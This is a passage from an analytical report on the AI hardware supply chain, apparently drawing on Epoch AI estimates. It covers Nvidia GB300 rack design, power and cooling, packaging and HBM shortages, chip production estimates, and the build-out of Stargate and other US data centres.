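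A model too large for one GPU must be split across many, which constantly exchange results. Inside the rack they do this over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs. Each GPU has 18 links, two to each of the nine switch trays, so any GPU can reach any other through a switch. Together, the links provide 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU, counting both directions, and 130 terabytes a second for the rack. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) shows the switches in the middle, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other. This layout keeps the copper cables at the back of the rack short.

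NVLink connects GPUs only within a GB300 rack. Outside the rack, each GPU sends data over an ordinary network at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second each way, nine times as much. This difference is the main reason why Nvidia sells 72 GPUs as one machine, and why engineers try to keep the GPUs that exchange the most data in the same rack.

Repairs can be expensive. When Nvidia showed the GB300 board in 2025, Lockwood noted that the processors, GPUs and network chips were all in sockets, so each could be replaced separately. In the version that Lenovo sells, however, the Grace processor is soldered on, and if it fails the customer has to replace the whole module. Lenovo advises customers who want quick repairs to keep spare trays equal to at least 2% of those in use. A site with 100 racks would therefore buy at least 36 trays, holding 144 GPUs, to keep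 as spares.

### Power and cooling

A GB300 rack draws 135 kilowatts and can peak at 155, according to Lenovo Press. Nvidia gives about 120 kilowatts for the earlier GB200 rack. The GB300 rack's 72 GPUs use about 101 kilowatts, at 1,400 watts each, and its Grace processors use another 11, counting their memory. That leaves about 23 kilowatts for the switches, network chips, drives and fans.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site needs about 200 kilowatts in total for each GB300 rack. A one-gigawatt campus would therefore hold just under 5,000 of them, or about 5,800 racks using the 1,200-watt B200.

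Power shelves turn the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into a copper bar that runs down the back of the rack. Each shelf supplies 33 kilowatts. Six are enough to run the rack, and customers who want spares in case some fail can order eight. At 50 volts, 135 kilowatts means a current of 2,700 amps. The bar is rated for only 1,400, which is presumably why the shelves feed it from both the top and the bottom.

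Training also makes the power draw swing, because the GPUs tend to speed up and slow down together. Nvidia's racks store some energy to smooth these swings, and can deliberately burn power when the load would otherwise fall too fast.

Air alone cannot easily carry away this much heat from a single cabinet, so coolant flows through metal plates that sit directly on the GPUs, Grace processors and switches. Pipes at the back take it to a heat exchanger. The incoming water can be as warm as 45°C, so in most climates a site can do without chillers for much of the year. Lenovo's version of the rack keeps eight fans in each compute tray for the drives and other small parts, although Nvidia calls the rack fully liquid-cooled. Lenovo Press's product guide gives the split as roughly 90% liquid and 10% air, while its *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 118 kilowatts to liquid and 18 to air, or about 87%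 liquid. A data centre that buys these racks therefore needs both water pipes and air conditioning.

### Who puts the racks together

The Taiwanese contract manufacturers that assemble Nvidia's racks are moving some of the work closer to American customers. Foxconn has a large plant for Nvidia systems in Mexico, and in April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would also build its AI machines in Houston and Wistron would build them in the Dallas area. Nvidia expected both Texas plants to be raising output by mid-2026. In July 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) described a supply chain that "now starts and ends in the U.S.", although packaging, a step in between, was still done offshore.

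Weight is one reason to assemble the racks near the buyer. A finished GPU is small and worth tens of thousands of dollars, so it makes sense to send it by air. The 27 trays in a rack weigh about 675 kg, not counting the frame, power shelves and pipes. Manufacturers can make the trays in one country and fit them into racks in another.

The assembler tests the whole rack before shipping it, because tests of single trays can miss faults in the many cables and coolant connections. Lenovo ships its racks without coolant, which the customer adds on site.

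### Borders and weeks

| Stage | Where it happens | What the product crosses next |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Tainan, some near Phoenix | Nothing from Tainan; US to Taiwan from Phoenix |
| HBM3E stacks | Mostly South Korea | South Korea to Taiwan, sometimes through Malaysia |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | Nothing, or Taiwan to Mexico or the US |
| Boards, trays and racks | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas | The border of the buyer's country, if the rack comes from abroad |

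The number of border crossings depends heavily on the route. If TSMC makes the dies in Tainan and Foxconn builds the rack in Taiwan, the processors cross one border to reach a customer in Texas. Dies from Phoenix that go into a rack built in Mexico cross three, from the US to Taiwan, on to Mexico and back into the US. A Korean memory stack that stops in Malaysia on the way to the same rack crosses four. Racks for Abu Dhabi go through the same stages except the last, and their destination matters to export officials as soon as the seller knows it.

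Epoch AI assumes that a GPU goes on sale about ten weeks (range 8 to 14) after TSMC finishes its processor wafer. Packaging the dies with memory, assembly and testing take about eight of those weeks (range 6 to 10). These are averages from industry sources, and times can differ between chips. The figures exclude the time TSMC needs to make the wafer, typically around three months, and any time the GPU waits for a rack after its sale.

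If TSMC finished the first GB300 wafers in Arizona in late July 2026, it would have started them in about April. Packaging would have started around the middle of August, and the GPUs would have gone on sale in early October. The flight to Taiwan takes hours and adds little to a process this long, even with customs and handling.

Nvidia always has a lot of money tied up in chips that it cannot yet sell. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of unfinished products, as much as its stock of finished ones, and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the raw materials bought for GPUs were HBM, which Nvidia has to secure before packaging can start. It also estimates that about 70% of the unfinished chips had already entered packaging and so had their memory attached. Nvidia can still change which customer gets such a chip, but it can no longer move the memory to another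 chip.

### What changes with Vera Rubin

Like the GB300 rack, the Vera Rubin rack that Nvidia launched in January 2026 has 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and 576 HBM stacks. The processors are now called Vera instead of Grace. In earlier plans, the rack was called NVL144 because each GPU's two dies were counted separately.

In its Rubin racks, Nvidia has doubled the speed of NVLink to 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU and removed the cables from inside the trays, which it says makes assembly up to 18 times faster. Each GPU draws more power than a B300, so liquid now cools the whole tray, without fans. A data centre built for GB300 racks may need more power and cooling to take the same number of Rubin racks.

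The base dies that TSMC makes for SK hynix's HBM4 travel from Taiwan to South Korea and back before packaging begins, whereas an HBM3E stack usually crosses between the two only once.

TSMC does not yet run Rubin's 3-nanometre process in Arizona. It plans to do so in its second plant there, where the first equipment was due to be installed in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Production normally begins many months after installation. Until then TSMC has to make all of Rubin's processor dies in Taiwan, so Arizona's share of Nvidia's output will probably fall as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

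## How many chips can the chain produce, and what limits it?

An AI chip needs processor dies, HBM and time on a packaging line, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips the industry can make. Companies rarely reveal how much they have of each. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, and Nvidia only occasionally says how many GPUs it has shipped. The most detailed public estimate is a model by Epoch AI, which covers the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. It estimates how many chips each company made, works out the components those chips needed and compares the totals with world supply.

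### Counting chips from revenue

Epoch AI estimates how many GPUs Nvidia sells from its quarterly "compute" revenue, which comes mostly from GPUs and the servers around them. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between GPU models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. It estimates the price of a B300 in a GB300 system at $38,000 to $49,000, so $10 billion of revenue from them would mean 204,000 to 263,000 GPUs.

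Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only about 2% below Huang's, but its Blackwell count is 15% below his, and that gap matters more because each Blackwell GPU carries so much memory.

Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI cannot use their chip sales revenue to estimate how many they make. Instead, it estimates Google's number from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges production of the chips, and Amazon's mostly from a total Amazon disclosed.

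Some chips use up components without bringing in any revenue. After the US blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds both groups to its count, along with other chips in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It assumes that factories used the components eight to ten weeks before each sale.

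### Turning chips into components

For each model of chip, Epoch AI makes three calculations:

- Processor wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

TSMC packages many chips on each CoWoS wafer. Analysts put its CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and projected 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew steadily between those dates.

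Processor output can be estimated from TSMC's revenue for each generation of wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8 billion. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's 3-nanometre capacity, so the world total for the quarter would be about 445,000.

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because sales are the best guide to supply. Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split each year's total into quarters, Epoch AI divides one maker's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, if a maker had $6 billion of HBM sales and a 60% share, the market would be $10 billion.

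Many of these inputs are guesses, including the yields, the number of packages per wafer and the contents of Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI runs the model many times with different plausible values and trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly figures. The model also leaves out stocks held for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates how much memory they took.

Other analysts' estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000. SemiAnalysis' figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 are a little lower than Epoch AI's in every quarter. The largest gap in percentage terms is for Google's chips in 2024, for which JP Morgan estimated 70,000 CoWoS wafers and Epoch AI 51,000. The agreement supports these estimates, but less strongly than independent counts would, because analysts often rely on the same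 industry reports.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

The four American designers took 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose over the same period, from about 64% at the end of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025, 92% in the third and 97% in the fourth.

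Part of the change came from chips carrying more memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in an H100, an earlier Hopper chip. Nvidia's share of the HBM market rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while the market nearly doubled. The other cause was the US ban on selling HBM to China, which took effect at the end of December 2024. Chinese companies stocked up beforehand, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month.

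These shares alone do not prove a shortage. HBM has few uses outside AI, so the four designers would take most of it even in a surplus. Other designers also use TSMC's packaging lines, so a share of 84% does not mean that the other 16% stood idle. Suppliers' statements at the time are stronger evidence. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and SK hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025.

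Processor wafers were much easier to get. The four designers' share of the most advanced wafers rose from 7% in 2024 to 10% in 2025, or about 12% by another Epoch AI estimate. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

Spending on components more than doubled in a year, and HBM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
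| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Processor wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the cost in the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73% after allowing for uncertainty in every component, Digital Today reports.

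### All three are tight in late 2026

Epoch AI's component figures stop at the end of 2025, but the HBM market has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates HBM sales of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Counterpoint Research found that they nearly doubled over the following year. That would bring quarterly sales close to $19 billion, more than the total for 2024. Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK hynix imply about $20 billion if Micron kept its 18% share. Supply is still short. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of the company's output for the next year, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

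Processor wafers have become a more serious limit because Rubin uses 3-nanometre wafers, which phone makers and designers of other chips also want. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it reaches its target, but Wei told analysts on the October earnings call that it is making an exception for 3 nanometres (transcribed in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC plans to start production at new 3-nanometre plants in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Japan and again in Tainan in 2028. Until the first of these opens, TSMC has to get extra wafers from existing plants, partly by converting 5-nanometre machines.

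Packaging is also tight again. In July Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In October he said the gap between AI demand and supply was still large, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says expansion is slow because some packaging machines now take up to eight months to arrive and each new GPU generation takes longer to test. Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin may take seven times as long.

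Even so, TSMC has expanded faster than the analysts behind Epoch AI's projection expected. Later estimates of its monthly CoWoS capacity are higher, but they do not agree with each other:

| Date | Wafers a month | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Earlier projections used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Analysts cited by UDN in September |
| End of 2027 | 180,000 | UBS, cited by UDN |
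| 2027 | 227,000 (target) | TrendForce, cited by Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | Analysts cited by UDN in September |

Other companies are adding packaging lines. UBS expects the Taiwanese firm ASE to increase its capacity from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 70,000 a month at the end of 2027, while the research firm DIGITIMES expects 45,000. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its chips from the first half of 2027.

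Of the three, memory looks like the tightest. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, relays press reports that Nvidia has lowered its speed requirement for HBM4 and will use some 8-layer stacks where it had planned 12-layer ones. Using smaller stacks would not ease a packaging shortage, because a GPU with less memory takes up just as much packaging capacity.

### From CoWoS wafers to megawatts

A rough calculation shows what these wafer counts mean for data centres. It treats all of Nvidia's packaging as if it went into B300s.

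| Step | Assumption | Result for one month |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS wafers | Average for 2026, if capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia's wafers | 60%, close to its share in 2025 | 60,000 |
| Packages started | 17 per wafer | 1,020,000 |
| Working GPUs | 95% packaging yield | 969,000 |
| NVL72 racks | 72 GPUs each | about 13,500 |
| Power for the whole site | 200 kilowatts per rack | about 2,700 megawatts |

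The least certain number in this estimate is the 17 packages per wafer. A Blackwell package covers about 2,900 square millimetres, roughly the area of a 54-millimetre square. With a 3-millimetre margin around the edge of the wafer, 17 such squares fit, in rows of 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2. Real packages are not perfectly square, so TSMC may get fewer. Each package lost per wafer would cut the total by 57,000 GPUs a month.

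Nvidia's sales suggest that the result is too high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts its data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October. If compute made up 80–85% of that, as in recent years, and every GPU sold at Epoch AI's price for a B300, Nvidia sold between 590,000 and 800,000 a month, enough to fill 1,600 to 2,200 megawatts of data centres. Part of the difference arises because Nvidia also uses CoWoS wafers for other products and because nearly $20 billion of the revenue came from Rubin systems. Another part may be packaging capacity for which there was not enough memory.

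All the AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 20 including the rest of the site. Even at the lower figures of 1,600 to 2,200 megawatts a month, Nvidia alone would match the 20-gigawatt total in 9 to 13 months.

The number of GPUs will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces five-patch packages, compared with 3.5 patches for Blackwell, and only about 12 squares of that size fit on a wafer. *UDN's 2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES forecast of 2.165 million TSMC CoWoS wafers and 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of the chips. That is about 10 AI chips per TSMC wafer, a figure that is low partly because some of the wafers will carry ordinary server processors.

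### What one shortage does to everything else

Components have to arrive in fixed proportions. A CoWoS wafer of 17 B300 packages needs 136 HBM stacks and 34 working processor dies, which is about what one processor wafer yields. If a tenth of the stacks are missing, TSMC cannot make up for them with more dies.

Suppose that in one month TSMC could package a million GPUs and had dies for 1.1 million, but the memory makers delivered enough HBM for only 800,000. TSMC would package 800,000, leaving a fifth of its packaging capacity idle. Nvidia could use the dies for the other 300,000 later, but even a large delivery of HBM the next month would make up the 200,000-GPU shortfall only if the packaging line had spare capacity.

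In mid-2025, according to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, stocks built up in the older, solid-silicon version of CoWoS, while supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. In 2026, packaging shortages have delayed deliveries of finished processor wafers, according to analysts cited in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*.

Finished GPUs can also pile up if the buildings or the power to run them are late. Because of this risk, TSMC sends its own teams to check construction and electricity supply at US data centres before it commits to new plants. Wei said in October that the results so far were good.

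### Who gets served first

When a supplier sells out, customers that booked early are served first, and Nvidia has the largest known bookings. Its commitments to buy components and production capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it said the latest increase was mainly for memory over several years. About $203 billion of the total falls in its next financial year, from February 2027 to January 2028. Nvidia has not yet paid most of the money.

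Some customers pay suppliers in advance. SK hynix's long-term contracts run for up to five years and require deposits, so that customers turn their plans into orders, according to 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (2026). Epoch AI notes that some SK hynix customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, and even for the lithography machines in them. Nvidia has signed an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), and has said that it may prepay other suppliers to speed up expansion. A customer that pays for a production line can usually expect first access to its output.

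Customers who place large orders also get lower prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027, and AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. For a GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM4, like Rubin, the difference is about $1,600 to $1,800. TSMC is reportedly considering extra charges for customers who want more wafers than they were originally allocated, which would also favour those who planned furthest ahead.

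Nvidia's bookings have not shut its rivals out. SK hynix has long-term contracts with many other customers. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which work on Google's chips, to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, about as many as Nvidia will add that year.

Reserving so much is also a risk for Nvidia. Huang told senior executives in August that he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory Nvidia had promised to buy while its largest customers were moving to other chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. SK hynix is also limiting its risk by building the shells of its new plants early, but opening the cleanrooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires.

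## How do the racks reach Stargate and other US data centres?

Stargate is a group of American data centres that serve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced the project in January 2025, with a planned budget of $500 billion over four years. Its first site, at Abilene in west Texas, is the only one known to have AI chips in use, and the contracts behind the racks are easiest for outsiders to trace there.

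### Who orders, builds and pays at Abilene

OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle, which rents the buildings from the developer Crusoe (Hemmadi, 2025, *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI’s biggest data centre*). Oracle buys the racks, and another company, Lancium, owns the land.

Crusoe shares the cost of the buildings with the asset manager Blue Owl and the advisory firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, through a $15 billion joint venture that Crusoe (2025) described in May 2025. Banks led by JPMorgan Chase lent the venture $2.3 billion for the first two buildings and $7.1 billion for the other six, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). These loans cover nearly two-thirds of the cost. The research firm Sacra gives the lease length as 15 years.

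Oracle pays nothing for a large building until the developer hands it over ready for use, and only then buys the equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. The equipment costs more than the building. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on about 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene (Tom's Hardware's *Oracle has reportedly placed an order for $40 billion*). That is $100,000 per chip, roughly twice the price per GPU in a rack that costs $3.7–4 million. The price per GPU would match if the newspaper's sources were counting superchips, which hold two GPUs each, but the campus can hold only half of the resulting 800,000 GPUs.

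To pay for this, Oracle borrowed $43 billion in the year to May 2026 and sold $20 billion of shares that summer. It also increasingly asks customers to pay for the hardware. In June Oracle (2026) told investors that unnamed customers had prepaid for, or supplied, $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at Abilene, but under contracts like these the customer may own the racks while Oracle only runs them.

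Much of this spending depends on OpenAI, whose contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion. If OpenAI cut back, Oracle would still owe the rent and would be left with outdated GPUs. Oracle argues that old GPUs keep their value. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, as saying that GPUs whose contracts ended in the summer of 2026 brought in 20% more than before, although most were at least four years old. But those prices are due to a shortage, and Oracle would still need to find new tenants if the shortage had ended.

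### Who ships the racks

Foxconn probably built most of the racks at Abilene, although the evidence is indirect. TrendForce's *Foxconn Reportedly Lands Exclusive AI Server Orders for U.S. Stargate AI Project* (2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report of this, and DigiTimes calls Foxconn Oracle's largest supplier of AI servers. The evidence is clearer for the next generation of racks. In October 2026 UDN reported that Foxconn's Texas plant was making servers for Oracle, and that the head of Oracle's cloud infrastructure had visited to see Vera Rubin racks being made. Racks can also come from Foxconn's plants abroad, since the US tariff on advanced chips exempts chips for American data centres.

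A rack can change owners on its way to the data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be the assembler. The assembler then has to wait for its own customer to pay. Foxconn's operations used about $3.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026 even though its profits rose, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026).

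In November 2025, OpenAI also made its own agreement with Foxconn to design racks that American plants can build. The agreement gives OpenAI early access to the systems and an option, but no obligation, to buy them.

The first racks arrived at Abilene in June 2025, and Oracle took about three months to turn them into a working data hall. Crusoe announced at the end of September that the first phase was live.

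### What is running at Abilene

The plan is for eight buildings with up to 50,000 GPUs each, or 400,000 in all, enough to fill about 5,600 racks. Crusoe's announcement lists 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, but taken literally that would mean 50,000 racks, and one building would need six gigawatts. The campus will draw about 1.2 gigawatts, including 824 megawatts for computing.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, official filings and company statements to date the opening of each building. The GPU totals below assume that every building holds the full 50,000.

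| Buildings | In use from | Basis for the date | Computing load so far | GPUs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images | 103 MW | 50,000 |
| 2 | December 2025 | State filing, satellite images | 206 MW | 100,000 |
| 3 and 4 | About late May 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate | 412 MW | 200,000 |
| 5 and 6 | By 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors | 618 MW | 300,000 |
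| 7 and 8 | About 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate | 824 MW | 400,000 |

Oracle has confirmed six buildings and 618 megawatts at Abilene. Its other statements also support a figure of about 300,000 GPUs there. It reported more than 96,000 in December 2025, and later said that it had delivered 131,000 between June and August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months. That implies about 69,000 for the earlier period and about 296,000 in total. Oracle also said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at the site.

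The opening dates of the last two buildings are less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would open about seven months after March 2026, because it looked then much as Building 3 had about seven months before opening. Estimates based on how buildings look have been wrong before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a report of 17 April 2026, put the running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts because four buildings looked finished from above. Five days later, Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts were in operation, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts, which covered only the first two buildings and included cooling and other overheads (Epoch AI's *Changelog*).

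Public lists of GPU clusters are even less reliable. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted about 100,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs in use worldwide on 1 July 2026, against 1.66 million that companies had only announced. Oracle had reported nearly 100,000 at Abilene alone seven months earlier.

### The other Stargate sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists six more American sites. The table gives the planned capacity of each whole site, including cooling. The G42 campus in Abu Dhabi also carries the Stargate name.

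| Site | Builder | Owner of the hardware | Planned capacity | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Gas engines on site |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Gas fuel cells on site |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Grid |
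| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Mostly on site |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Grid |

SoftBank is involved mainly at Milam County and Lordstown, and the Lordstown site is primarily a factory for servers and data-centre equipment. Epoch AI expected the five larger sites to reach full capacity at the end of 2028.

The site in Shackelford County, about 20 km from Abilene, is probably the next to open. Nothing was running there in July 2026, but Vantage planned to hand over the first building late in the year. In September Oracle called the site its next gigawatt-scale campus. Oracle also said it would deliver its first Vera Rubin systems to customers by the end of November, but did not say where.

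### Amazon's and SpaceX's campuses

Amazon started building a campus for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Crusoe started building Stargate's campus at Abilene. Amazon's campus passed one gigawatt first, in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026).

New Carlisle runs on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, so it doesn't need Nvidia racks, but it does compete with Abilene for the HBM and most of the CoWoS packaging that go into them. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, also compete for these supplies, and Anthropic planned to buy TPUs in large numbers in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that AMD, Google and Amazon together took roughly a fifth of the world's HBM in 2025. The chips that Amazon plans to have Intel package will still need HBM.

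SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, combines roles that Stargate splits between OpenAI and Oracle. It owns the GPUs, uses some for its own models and rents others to Anthropic and Google. DonanımHaber's *SpaceX, 1 milyon Nvidia GPU alıyor* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre had more than 550,000 GPUs, mostly Blackwell. Air Street Press gave about 110,000 for the same site that month and classed them as still being installed. Neither company statements nor Epoch AI's pages show which figure is more accurate.

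SpaceX has also ordered about 13,000 GB300 racks, for delivery between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. These hold 936,000 GPUs, equal to five to seven weeks of Nvidia's sales at its autumn 2026 rate. They will need about 2.6 gigawatts of site power, more than twice as much as Abilene.

### What holds up a site when the racks exist

A GPU goes on sale less than six months after TSMC starts its wafer, whereas the first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation. Developers therefore have to commit to a building and its power supply long before anyone makes the chips for it, and a delay can leave them with a site designed for the wrong generation of chips.

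Oracle and OpenAI gave up a plan to expand Abilene to about two gigawatts, and the timing of new chips seems to have been one reason. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) relays reports that the two had failed to agree on financing and that the extra power was about a year away. By then Rubin would be on sale, but the new halls would be opening with Blackwell. OpenAI said only that it had decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the neighbouring plot in March 2026 for a 900-megawatt project with its own power plant (WTOP News, *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion*, 2026). Crusoe plans to power up the first of the two buildings in mid-2027.

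**Grid connections and permits.** Texas's grid operator stopped approving new large data-centre connections in August 2026, pending an audit due by 10 December. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September and resumed on 17 November. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a new pause, which the governor-elect has promised from January, would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity if it lasted until September 2027. Slow construction is a bigger problem, according to the same analysis, and is already pushing nearly a third of the capacity that Rystad expects for 2027–28 past its planned year.

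Rystad expects US data centres of all kinds to add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 a year, out of 300 gigawatts announced. At the autumn 2026 rate of sales, Nvidia's chips would fill 19 to 26 gigawatts of data centres a year worldwide. The US could therefore house most of today's output, but not if chip production keeps growing as fast as TSMC and the memory makers plan.

Developers often build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Cleanview found from satellite images that the gas turbines at Abilene, which can supply 360 megawatts, took 13 months to build. Those turbines mainly back up the grid, but the Shackelford County campus will depend on gas engines from the start. The engines' first permit covered 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. In November, within days of the regulator restarting its reviews, the power company VoltaGrid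 got a new permit for 620 engines and 2,582 megawatts, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

New Mexico has gone less well. Oracle's partners have kept building there without knowing whether they will have electricity, because the power plant needs an air-quality permit and the buildings do not. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* reports that in November the plant's developer gave up its right to a decision by the 23rd, because the state might otherwise have refused. SemiAnalysis has warned that problems with the gas supply could delay the site by a year or two, according to the Russian site ServerNews. Oracle told analysts in September that work there was going well and that neither New Mexico nor Wisconsin would affect its results for the year to May 2027 (Wallstreetcn). That assurance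 does not cover 2028, when the sites are due to be complete.

Racks that shed nearly all their heat into liquid must shut down if the liquid stops flowing. In early 2026, winter weather damaged cooling equipment at Abilene and shut several buildings for days. At least six of the seven Stargate sites use closed loops, which recirculate the same water. In the *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025), published by Representative Arrington's office, Oracle and OpenAI say each building uses about 12,600 gallons of water a year, roughly a tenth of what an American household uses. Closed loops use more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer, so Epoch AI estimates that the 1.4 gigawatts of computing planned for Shackelford County will need about two gigawatts in total.

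Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. In Georgia, a dispute with the utility delayed a separate $20 billion OpenAI project that would use three times as much electricity as Atlanta (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). Utilities are also asking for more money up front. From January, Virginia will require new customers of this size to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A site as large as Abilene could have to post $1.8 billion before it bought any racks. After the November elections, OpenAI began discussing whether to revise its capacity plans for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

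### How Nvidia divides its chips
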